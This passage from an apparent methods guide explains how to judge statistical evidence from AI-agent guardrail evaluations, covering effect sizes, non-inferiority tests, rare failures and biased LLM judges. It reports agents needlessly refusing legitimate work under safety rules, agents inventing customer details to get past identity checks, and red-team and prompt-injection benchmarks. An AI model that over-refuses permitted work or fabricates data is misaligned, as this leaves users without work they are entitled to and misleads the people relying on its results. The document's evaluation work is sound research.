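Statisticians call the 10-point gap in the constructed example, from 30% to 20%, a *risk difference*. The *relative reduction* is that difference as a share of the baseline rate, 10/30, or 33%. Dividing 1 by the risk difference gives the number of guarded runs it takes to prevent one unsafe run, here 1/0.10, or 10. (Medical researchers call this the number needed to treat.)

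The *odds ratio* divides the odds of an unsafe run with the guardrail by the odds without it:

(0.20/0.80) / (0.30/0.70) = 0.58.

*Cohen's h* is the difference between the two rates after a transformation:

h = 2 arcsin √0.30 − 2 arcsin √0.20 = 1.159 − 0.927 = 0.23.

Equal values of h are about equally easy to detect with a given number of runs, which helps when planning an evaluation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't depend on what the agent might do wrong.

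| Unsafe-action rate | Risk difference (points) | Relative reduction | Odds ratio | Cohen's h | Guarded runs per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 10 | 33% | 0.58 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 40% to 20% | 20 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.44 | 5 |
| 0.4% to 0.2% | 0.2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 500 |

A relative reduction of 50% can mean a drop of 20 percentage points or 0.2, so readers also need the baseline rate. StepGuard, for example, reduced mean attack success by 77.3%, or 17.9 percentage points. Many people would read an odds ratio of 0.58 as a 42% reduction in risk, even in a case where the risk fell by 33%. The reductions in odds and risk are close only when unsafe runs are rare.

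The size of a relative change also depends on whether a paper counts successes or failures. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, gave a coding agent 15 written rules derived from earlier agents' mistakes. The share of runs in which the agent correctly handled a planted problem rose from 25.0% to 62.7%, which the paper lists as a 150.7% improvement. The share in which it mishandled the problem fell from 75.0% to 37.3%, a relative reduction of 50%. Both changes are 37.7 percentage points.

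A paper should report an interval for whichever measure it uses. In the constructed example, the paired 95% interval of 3.0 to 17.0 percentage points corresponds to between 6 and 33 guarded runs for each unsafe run prevented.

### Why Cohen's d can be enormous

*Cohen's d* divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. If each run is one score, d in the constructed example is 0.23, the same as h. But a team could instead treat each repetition of the whole 100-task benchmark as one score. Luck on individual tasks mostly averages out over 100 tasks, so with the correlation assumed earlier, one system's repeated scores would have a standard deviation of only about 2.7 points. Dividing the 10-point difference by 2.7 gives a d of 3.7. With 1,000 similar tasks, d would be about 12, although the guardrail would still prevent 10 unsafe runs in every 100.

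*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how often customer-service agents completed airline tasks without breaking a rule. An agent built on GLM-4-9B, a small open model, did so in 1 of 150 episodes on its own and in 8 of 150 with a planner and a verifier that checked its actions. Each total comes from three runs of 50 tasks, and the standard deviation between runs was about 1.2 percentage points. Dividing the improvement of 4.7 points by that standard deviation gives a Cohen's d of about 4, five times the usual threshold for a large effect. Cohen's h, which is calculated from the two completion rates alone, is 0.30.

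### Small studies exaggerate what they find

Small studies are especially prone to the winner's curse described earlier. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which significant results overstate an effect the *exaggeration ratio*, or type M (magnitude) error. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that it grows as power falls and as the threshold becomes stricter. Leaving out the rare significant results in the wrong direction, their formula gives

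average significant estimate = true improvement + SE × φ(z − t) / (1 − Φ(z − t)).

SE is the standard error, t is the true improvement in standard errors, and z is the number of standard errors needed for significance. φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area to its left. The paired standard error in the constructed example is 3.57 points, which gives the following averages:

| True improvement (points) | Power at 0.05 | Average significant estimate at 0.05 | Power at 0.001 | Average significant estimate at 0.001 |
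|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 9 | 3% | 13 |
| 10 | 80% | 11 | 31% | 14 |
| 15 | 99% | 15 | 82% | 16 |

A guardrail that truly prevents 5 unsafe runs in 100 would appear to prevent 13, on average, in the evaluations that reach p < 0.001. A stricter threshold lets fewer useless guardrails pass, but it gives worse estimates of how much the useful ones help. Van Zwet and Cator proved that when power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

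Low statistical power is common. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median clinical trial in its sample had 13% power, and that a significant result at that power overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were also widespread in language-processing research.

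Methodologists disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens (2025) thinks there are better ways to teach the problem, such as showing the smallest observed difference that could be significant. In the constructed example, that difference is 7.0 points at a threshold of 0.05 and 11.7 at 0.001, so an evaluation of this size could not find a true 5-point improvement significant without overestimating it. Gelman, in a reply on the same page, still recommends calculating the ratio when designing a study. *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022) argues against using the observed effect as the estimate and favors the lower confidence limit, which is 3 points in this example.

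van Zwet and Cator recommend *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimate towards zero according to how large such effects usually are. If true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, the corrected estimate is

observed improvement × τ² / (τ² + SE²).

If τ is 10 points, which may be reasonable for comparisons with an unprotected agent, the 10-point improvement shrinks to 8.9 points. If τ is 3 points, which might suit comparisons with the best existing guardrail, the improvement shrinks to 4.1 points. Nobody has measured τ for guardrails, so these figures only illustrate how large the correction could be.

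### Testing whether the cost is acceptable

A guardrail can block legitimate actions, leave tasks unfinished and slow the agent down. Developers often want to show that these problems didn't increase, but an ordinary significance test can't show that.

Suppose the team runs its new guardrail and an older one on 200 harmless tasks. The older guardrail intervenes needlessly on 10 tasks (5%) and the new one on 16 (8%). Both intervene on 4 of these tasks, so only the new guardrail intervenes on 12 and only the older one on 6. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.24, and the team could truthfully write "no significant increase in needless interventions". But the 95% interval for the increase runs from −1.1 to 7.1 percentage points, so the new guardrail might intervene needlessly more than twice as often as the older one.

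*Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers made the mistake of claiming equivalence because a test for a difference wasn't significant.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes the method for medicine, and a guardrail team could apply it like this:

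1. Choose a credible comparison, such as a guardrail already in use.
2. Before collecting data, set a margin, the largest increase in needless interventions that would be acceptable. Say it is 5 points.
3. Take as the null hypothesis that the new guardrail is worse by 5 points or more.
4. Run both guardrails on the same harmless tasks and calculate a confidence interval for the increase.
5. Conclude that the new guardrail is non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below 5 points.

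The new guardrail fails this test because the interval's upper limit is 7.1 points. With the same proportions on 2,000 tasks, the interval would run from 1.7 to 4.3 points. The new guardrail would then be both significantly worse than the older one and non-inferior to it, because the whole interval would lie above zero but below the largest increase the team was prepared to accept.

A narrower margin requires more tasks. If the two guardrails were equally good but disagreed on 9% of harmless tasks, the team would need about 280 tasks for 80% power with a 5-point margin, and about 1,770 with a 2-point margin.

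*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia that used a non-inferiority margin of 8 points. The treatments differed by 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the trial established non-inferiority. Wang also established non-inferiority for agents that saw only a relevant selection of tools instead of the full catalogue. The margin for finding the right tool was 10 points, and the selection did better than the full catalogue by 1.4 points (95% interval 0 to 4.2).

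Other agent studies had too little data. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a system for enforcing policies on agents, set a 10-point margin but had only 15 tasks. Four of its six variants failed because their confidence intervals were too wide, and the paper calls the question unresolved. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, report that a cheaper way of running agents kept task success "within a 2-point non-inferiority margin" for three different backup models. The observed rates on 100 tasks were within that margin, but for one of the models the lower confidence limit was a loss of 5 points, so the result doesn't establish non-inferiority, as they acknowledge in their appendix.

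### Choosing the margin

Axelsson suggests asking how much worse than the existing treatment a new one could be and still be acceptable, given its other benefits. For a guardrail, this means deciding how much lost work a given reduction in harm would justify.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) instead bases the margin on the noise in the data. Its tables highlight a guardrail's utility if it is no lower than the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent's utility. In one set of tests, this permits a loss of 2.1 points across all the benchmarks combined but 8.8 points on one of them. A smaller benchmark makes this rule easier to pass, whereas it makes a proper non-inferiority test harder.

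A margin can also be too generous for a weak agent. In the retail tests by Sah and colleagues, the unprotected GLM-4-9B agent completed 4.9% of tasks. A guardrail that blocked everything would lose only 4.9 points and could pass with a 5-point margin. A common medical guideline prevents this by limiting the margin to half the benefit that the standard treatment has reliably shown over a placebo. The equivalent margin here would be at most about 2.5 points.

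Small losses can also add up. If each new guardrail is allowed to be 5 points worse than the last, the third could be 15 points worse than the original standard and still pass every test. Axelsson therefore advises choosing the comparison conservatively.

### AgentGuard: 129 gains and 32 adverse effects

Dai and Wang tested their rules, called AgentGuard, on 100 coding tasks. Each task combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent, Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7% (95% interval for the reduction 33.0 to 51.7 points, p < 0.001).

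Three reviewers then judged how the rules affected each of the 300 guarded runs. The paper reports 129 safety gains and "only 32 adverse effects".

| Effect of the rules | Runs | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented abnormal behaviour, no legitimate work lost | 100 | Safety gain |
| Prevented abnormal behaviour, legitimate work lost | 29 | Safety gain |
| No effect | 139 | Neutral |
| Legitimate work lost | 25 | Adverse effect |
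| New abnormal behaviour | 6 | Adverse effect |
| New abnormal behaviour and legitimate work lost | 1 | Adverse effect |

Each run could go into only one category, so the 29 runs with both a gain and a loss were counted only as gains. A loss of some kind occurred in 61 runs, including 55 that lost legitimate work. On safety alone, there were 129 gains and 7 losses, which is better than the headline result. The net gain of 122 runs is close to the drop of 127 in abnormal runs, which were counted separately.

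The reviewers agreed well with one another, but they could tell which runs had the rules because the rules appeared in the logs. They also had to decide which behavior the rules had caused, which is difficult because an agent can behave differently from run to run even without the rules.

The agent completed all the legitimate work in 49.0% of runs without the rules and 42.0% with them. Dai and Wang say that this difference (p = 0.199) provides "no evidence of a systematic reduction". But the 95% interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the result would not establish non-inferiority even with a margin of 15 points. The agent also needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules, however, and in none without them (p < 0.001).

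The rules still look worthwhile on these tasks. The share of runs in which the agent did everything right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The average run's time rose from 93.3 to 97.0 seconds and its cost from $0.158 to $0.162, but with more successes, the cost per fully successful run fell from about $0.73 to $0.46. However, every task contained a planted problem. On ordinary tasks, the rules would have less to prevent, and the agent might still refuse legitimate work.

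### Letting agents quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a much simpler safety system, an instruction telling agents to quit when they can't act safely. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated scenarios in which the user's request left out something important. For example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

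With the instruction, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. The paper calls this trade-off "highly favorable", but the averages include models that hardly ever quit.

| Model | Runs in which it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |
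| **Average of all 12** | | **+0.40** | **−0.03** |

Five models quit in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Their safety scores rose by 0.73 on average and their helpfulness scores fell by 0.15. This is still a good trade-off, but the drop in helpfulness is five times the published average. The scores have no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

All 144 scenarios were risky by design, so the study can't show how often the instruction would make an agent abandon an ordinary task. An agent that quits in 72% of these scenarios may be judging the risk well, or it may quit too readily on any task.

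### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues called a completed task a safe success if the agent broke no rules, and an unsafe success otherwise. Their agents handled simulated requests to change flights or retail orders, and had to follow rules such as checking the customer's identity. In the most protected version, a planner chose each step and a verifier with a copy of the rules checked every action before it ran. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could try again.

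| Model and tasks | Success, unprotected | Success, protected | Safe success, unprotected | Safe success, protected | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

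The paper reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, yet almost no tasks ended in safe success. The interception rate alone would have made the verifier look very effective. A common violation was inventing a customer's details. In one case, the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345 after the customer declined to identify themselves, and the system accepted it. An audit of the logs found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, so the verifier's figure and the audit's almost certainly cover different sets of violations.

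Sah and colleagues call the extra computation the "verifier tax". They also stress that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but the agents rarely succeeded without one either. With a verifier, they completed 18.7% of the tasks on which an action was rejected and nothing else went wrong, compared with 21.3% of the tasks without any rejection or error. The verifier used a lot of extra computation, reduced task success only a little, and made the agents only slightly safer.

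Both models are small, and a stronger agent might make better use of a rejection. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it.

### When an improvement is worth having

An unsafe-action rate counts a misfiled document and a stolen payment equally. In the AgentGuard study, abnormal behaviour ranges from running dangerous commands to making unsupported claims in a final report. The quitting study grades severity, but its scale gives one point both for a likely mild harm and for a possible severe one. Ordering the wrong size is an example of the first, and losing more than $1,000 is an example of the second. A rise of 0.40 could mean that many small risks disappeared or a few severe ones. It helps if a paper reports severe cases separately.

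How often people use the agent matters too. Even the small reduction from 0.4% to 0.2% in the first table would prevent 2,000 harmful runs in a million attacked ones.

Needless interventions also accumulate with use, usually faster than prevented unsafe runs, because most tasks are harmless. Suppose a company's agent performs 100,000 tasks a month and one in 1,000 contains an attack. The guardrail in the constructed example would prevent 10 unsafe runs among the 100 attacked tasks. If it intervenes needlessly on 8% of the harmless tasks, it causes about 8,000 interruptions, or 800 for each unsafe run it prevents. If one task in ten contained an attack, it would cause only about seven interruptions for each unsafe run prevented.

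From such figures, a company can work out the *minimum worthwhile effect*, the smallest risk difference that would justify using the guardrail:

minimum worthwhile effect = (harmless tasks × needless intervention rate × cost of an interruption) / (attacked tasks × cost of an unsafe run).

If an interruption costs $1 in lost time and an average unsafe run costs $1,000, the minimum worthwhile improvement is about 8 points. The observed improvement of 10 points exceeds that, but its interval runs from 3 to 17 points. The evaluation therefore shows that the guardrail reduces harm, but not that it reduces harm enough to justify the interruptions. If an unsafe run costs $4,000, the minimum falls to 2 points, and the whole interval is above it.

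Researchers should settle this figure before they see the results, as the agent memory study did with its 10-point target. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends separating statistical importance from engineering importance at the design stage, while the size of the evaluation can still change. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much prompt wording affects language models used as scorers, discloses that it set its threshold for a meaningful effect after the first results came in.

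Researchers who can't quantify harm may be able to base their margin on an earlier claim. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tested a method for letting language models exchange internal data instead of text. It preregistered a margin of 2.8 points, based on the overall gain that the method's developers had reported. In all seven main comparisons on one family of models, the confidence interval stayed within 2.14 points of zero, which is good evidence that the method didn't deliver a 2.8-point gain in those comparisons.

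## What can be concluded when failures are rare or absent?

Suppose the team in the constructed example improves its guardrail, reruns each of the 100 attack tasks once, and records no unsafe actions. The measured unsafe-action rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. A guardrail that lets through 1% of attacks would still have no failures on 100 independent tasks 37% of the time.

### The rule of three

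If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

When no failures occur in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. This *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3% with 100 cases, 0.6% with 500 and 0.1% with 3,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to the statistician James Hanley and restrict it to samples of more than 30.

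Repeated runs of the same task complicate the rule of three. When an agent is safe in all 500 runs across 100 tasks, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.6% if the runs are independent and 3% if all runs of a task end the same way. With no failures, the team can't estimate the correlation from its own data, so 3% is the cautious choice.

The limit is also much weaker for any one kind of failure. If the 100 tasks cover ten kinds of harm with ten tasks each, observing no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on any one kind. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) points out that limits on many unseen failures also need to account for multiplicity. With a Bonferroni correction, each of the ten limits rises to 41%.

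### 67 failures against none, and 4 against none

Invariant Labs' *Enhancing Browser Agent Safety with Guardrails* (2025) tests a guardrail on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for agents that use a web browser. The guardrail uses the agent's own language model to check the user's request and any text the agent is about to type into a page. The agent behaved harmfully in 67 tasks without protection, 38 with only the text check and none with both checks.

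Since no failures remained, the guardrail must have fixed 67 tasks and broken none. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 2/2⁶⁷, or about 10⁻²⁰, so luck can't explain the difference. By the rule of three, the failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 3%. The tested requests were openly harmful, and Invariant Labs leaves more sophisticated jailbreaks to future work.

A count of zero failures also depends on the scoring rule. Invariant Labs counted a run as harmful only if an LLM judge classified it as harmful *and* neither check had fired. The second condition was reasonable because the test websites logged text before the agent submitted it, so the judge sometimes attributed a post to the agent that the guardrail had stopped. But under this rule, a guardrail that flags everything would also score 0 out of 100, and Invariant Labs' article reports no results on harmless tasks.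 *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none.

A perfect score is much weaker evidence if the baseline rarely fails. If the baseline has unsafe outcomes on 4 of 100 tasks and the guardrail has none, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125 and Fisher's exact test gives 0.12. McNemar's exact test needs at least 11 tasks on which the two systems' outcomes differ to give p < 0.001, so even a perfect guardrail can't reach that level against a baseline with fewer than 11 failures. As models become safer, baselines will fall below 11 failures on more benchmarks.

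The rule of three is a poor way to rank systems. If one guardrail has no failures in 100 cases and another has none in 1,000, their upper limits are 3% and 0.3%, but the limits differ only because the second guardrail was tested on more cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare interventions can lead to incoherent assessments. For example, a guardrail with one failure in 100 cases has an observed rate of 1%, which looks better than the 3% upper limit for a guardrail with no failures in 100 cases.

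### How many cases it takes to compare low rates

For two systems with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent cases needed per system is approximately

n = (z + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 3.29 for 0.001, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The table applies the formula to guardrails that halve the unsafe-action rate.

| Unsafe-action rate | Cases per system at 0.05 | Cases per system at 0.001 |
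|---|---|---|
| 30% to 15% | 120 | 260 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 10,200 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 102,000 |

When failures are rare, detecting the same relative reduction takes about ten times as many cases if the failure rate is ten times lower. Running both systems on the same tasks can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the guardrail never fails on a task that the baseline handles safely, so if the failure rate drops from 2% to 1%, the two systems differ on only 1% of tasks. Detecting that drop with 80% power would then take about 790 tasks at a significance threshold of 0.05, or about 1,370 at 0.001. The savings will usually be smaller in practice, because rare failures depend partly on chance and the guardrail will sometimes fail on tasks that the baseline handles safely.

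Kaur calculated that eight well-known evaluation suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, had between 15% and 59% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

### How much evidence a clean benchmark carries

Even a benchmark that is too small to compare two systems can say something about one. Kaur measures how much, for red-team evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. In one, it produces harm at a worrying rate p, and in the other at half that rate. Statisticians call a Bayes factor between two fixed rates a *likelihood ratio*. For a clean result on n prompts, with the worrying rate on top, it is

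[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, a result with no failures is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. Kaur expresses this as 3.8 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Someone who started with even odds would end up 93% sure that the model has the lower rate. If the worrying rate is 0.01%, the same result provides only 0.04 bits, which would raise that person's confidence from 50% to 51%.

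| Worrying rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Evidence from a clean result | Evidence from exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 bits for the lower rate | 2.8 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 7% | 1.9 bits for the lower rate | 0.9 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.4 bits for the lower rate | 0.6 bits for the worrying rate |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 1.0 bit for the worrying rate |

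The last column changes direction because a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is reassuring. Kaur emphasizes that above a rate of about 0.13%, a result with no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than a result with one. That is less striking than it sounds because above about 0.27%, both results favor the lower rate.

The same formula gives a rate below which a clean result is nearly worthless. If a benchmark can have at most N prompts and a useful result must at least double the odds of the lower rate, the boundary is about

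0.69 / (0.5 × N).

With a limit of 100,000 prompts, the boundary is 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The boundary depends on the assumptions. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, someone who starts from even odds should require a hundredfold shift, which raises the boundary to about 0.009%. Some kinds of test can also exceed 100,000, since OpenAI has analysed about 1.3 million conversations in one study.

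All these figures assume approximately independent prompts, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.1, the design effect reduces the effective sample size from 520 to about 153 and the evidence from 3.8 bits to roughly 1.1. The harm rates are also assumptions, because few developers have published measured ones. The figures set the acceptable rate at half the worrying rate, and a clean result would carry about twice as many bits if the acceptable rate were close to zero.

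Better attacks can provide more evidence than more prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign then provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the system is safe, as much as a clean result on about 4,400 prompts when the worrying rate is 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.9 bits. These success rates are invented, and measuring the rate for dangerous systems requires a reference system known to be dangerous. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker tries, because each attempt builds on the last.

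### Searching for unlikely failures

An agent that handles a task safely in five runs may still reach an unsafe outcome once in 1,000 runs. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for such outcomes instead of waiting for them to appear in a few sampled runs.

The BOA program builds a tree of the possible runs of one task. It extends each branch four tokens at a time, carries out any valid tool calls and uses an LLM judge to score the results. It starts with a wide range of openings, then concentrates on the branches that look most dangerous. It drops branches that are much less likely than a typical run of the same length, using a cutoff the user chooses. The *safety score* is the safe runs' share of the total probability of all runs above the cutoff, so a score of 1 means that all those runs are safe.

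Lin, Suri and colleagues tested four models on 72 tasks, including some that all four had handled safely in a standard test. That test used a single run in which the model always picked its most likely next token. On the tasks that all four had handled safely, Llama-3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88, so their search found unsafe runs that the standard test had missed.

This score leaves out everything below the cutoff. In the experiments, the paper also describes it as the share of *explored* runs that were safe, and BOA explores dangerous branches on purpose. The score therefore doesn't mean that the agent would be unsafe in 12% of ordinary runs, and it isn't comparable to an attack success rate from another study.

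Two safety scores are comparable only if the tasks, sampling settings, judge, cutoff and amount of search all match. The amount of search is hard to match. With the same ten-minute limit per task, BOA generated about 93,000 tokens per task for the smallest model, which kept making invalid tool calls, and 1,100 for the largest. A slow guardrail could look safer because it leaves BOA less time to search.

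Search also doesn't increase the number of tasks. In a comparison of defences on seven prompt-injection attacks, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.80 without a defence and 1.00 with either of two written defences. With only seven attacks, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.016, however thorough the search. If a defence leaves no unsafe runs that a search could reach on those seven attacks, up to 35% of similar attacks could still have such runs.

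### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

An unsafe run shows that a failure is possible, but a developer also needs to know how often it happens. One way to estimate this is *importance sampling*, in which researchers sample from a model altered to fail more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

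*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. It tested the method on two small language models, using artificial events whose true probabilities could be checked. For events rarer than one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 averaged a factor of about 16. Estimates with errors this large can separate one in a million from one in a billion, but they can't show that a guardrail has halved a rate. Importance sampling can also fail badly if the altered model it samples from seldom produces the kinds of failure that matter most in the original.

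When failures are rare, a test with too few runs can miss a real improvement. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to write a security check that doesn't leak secrets through its running time. Typically, neither the original model nor the retrained one failed in 2,000 runs, so those runs couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

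Reichherzer and colleagues also propose a method that needs fewer runs than a direct count. It reverses the effect of the training and pushes the model further in that direction until failures become common, then extrapolates back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. With batches of about 1,000 labeled runs, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of a direct count. Of the other four, one was five times too high and another about eight times too low. The method needs the model's token probabilities from before and after training, so it suits a retrained model better than a guardrail that runs outside the model. It was tested only on short pieces of code.

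Any such estimate also depends on the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often artificially generated prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They caution that these are not estimates of how often this happens in real use.

### Common failures and severe ones

The rate that a guardrail paper reports mostly reflects common failures. In the constructed example, the guardrail cuts unsafe runs from 30% to 20%. Suppose some of those unsafe runs delete a company's database, a severe failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs without the guardrail and 0.2% with it. In 500 runs per system, the expected number of deletions is 0.5 without the guardrail and 1 with it. If the runs are independent, there is a 22% chance that the team sees no deletions in either system. Detecting the doubling with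 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 would take about 23,500 independent runs per system.

If an ordinary unsafe run costs $100 and a deletion costs $100,000, the guardrail saves about $10 per attacked run by reducing ordinary failures but loses $100 per attacked run by increasing deletions. These costs don't change the p-value for the overall rate. A guardrail could have both effects if it recognizes scam emails but sometimes interrupts the agent while it is moving a database, after it has deleted the old copy but before it has saved the new one.

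One set of failures can be a poor predictor of another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's attempts to predict whether kinds of disallowed chatbot content would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. Comparing the models on prompts that had previously provoked bad behavior gave the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance. Having the new model answer a random sample of real past conversations was right 92% of the time. Both figures cover only cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

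Simulating ordinary conversations is a poor way to find very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, the simulation is unlikely to include it.

A team can learn more about a severe failure by separately estimating how often the agent meets a situation where the failure is possible and how often it fails in that situation. If 300 independent test tasks that present such a situation produce no failures, the rule of three limits the failure rate in those situations to 1%. If, according to usage logs, such situations arise in one task in 10,000, the overall failure rate is at most about one in a million. That may still be too high for a widely used system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes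 that a behavior with a probability of one in a million can occur thousands of times a day at the largest scale.

This calculation works only if the test tasks resemble real situations. Kaur found that prompts in two popular red-team benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary user requests. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

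## Can the p-value be trusted when a language model does the scoring?

A statistical test does not check whether its labels are correct. If an LLM judge labeled the runs in the constructed example, the p-value applies to the difference in what the judge flagged, which may not match the difference in what the agent did.

Suppose the true unsafe-action rates are 30% without the guardrail and 20% with it. The judge misses 15% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, whichever system produced them. On average it flags 0.85 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 29% of the baseline's runs, and by the same calculation 21% of the guarded runs. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the naive p-value rises from 0.00026 to 0.0035. In general, when the judge errs equally on both systems,

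measured gap = true gap × (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

Equal errors make a real improvement harder to detect, but they don't create one, because a true gap of zero stays at zero.

### A judge that errs more on one system

Now suppose the guardrail doesn't make the agent any safer, and 20% of runs are unsafe with or without it. But it does make the agent's output sound more careful, which causes the judge to miss 30% of the unsafe runs with the guardrail, compared with 10% in the baseline. The judge wrongly flags 5% of safe runs in both cases.

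The measured rates are then 22% for the baseline and 18% with the guardrail. If the measured gap comes out at exactly 4 points, more runs only make the false result more significant, as with the faulty scoring script described earlier:

| Independent runs per system | p-value for the false 4-point improvement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.0016 |
| 5,000 | 0.0000006 |

A harmful guardrail could also pass. If it raised the true rate from 20% to 22%, the measured rate would still fall from 22% to 19.3%.

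The usual check on a judge would not reveal this problem. Across both systems, the judge agrees with the truth on 92% of runs. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), is 0.75. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial agreement".

Even a small difference in the judge's accuracy between two versions of a product can reverse a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the new version actually produces 2 percentage points more good answers, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognize a good answer when it comes from that version. The evaluation therefore shows a loss of 0.25 points.

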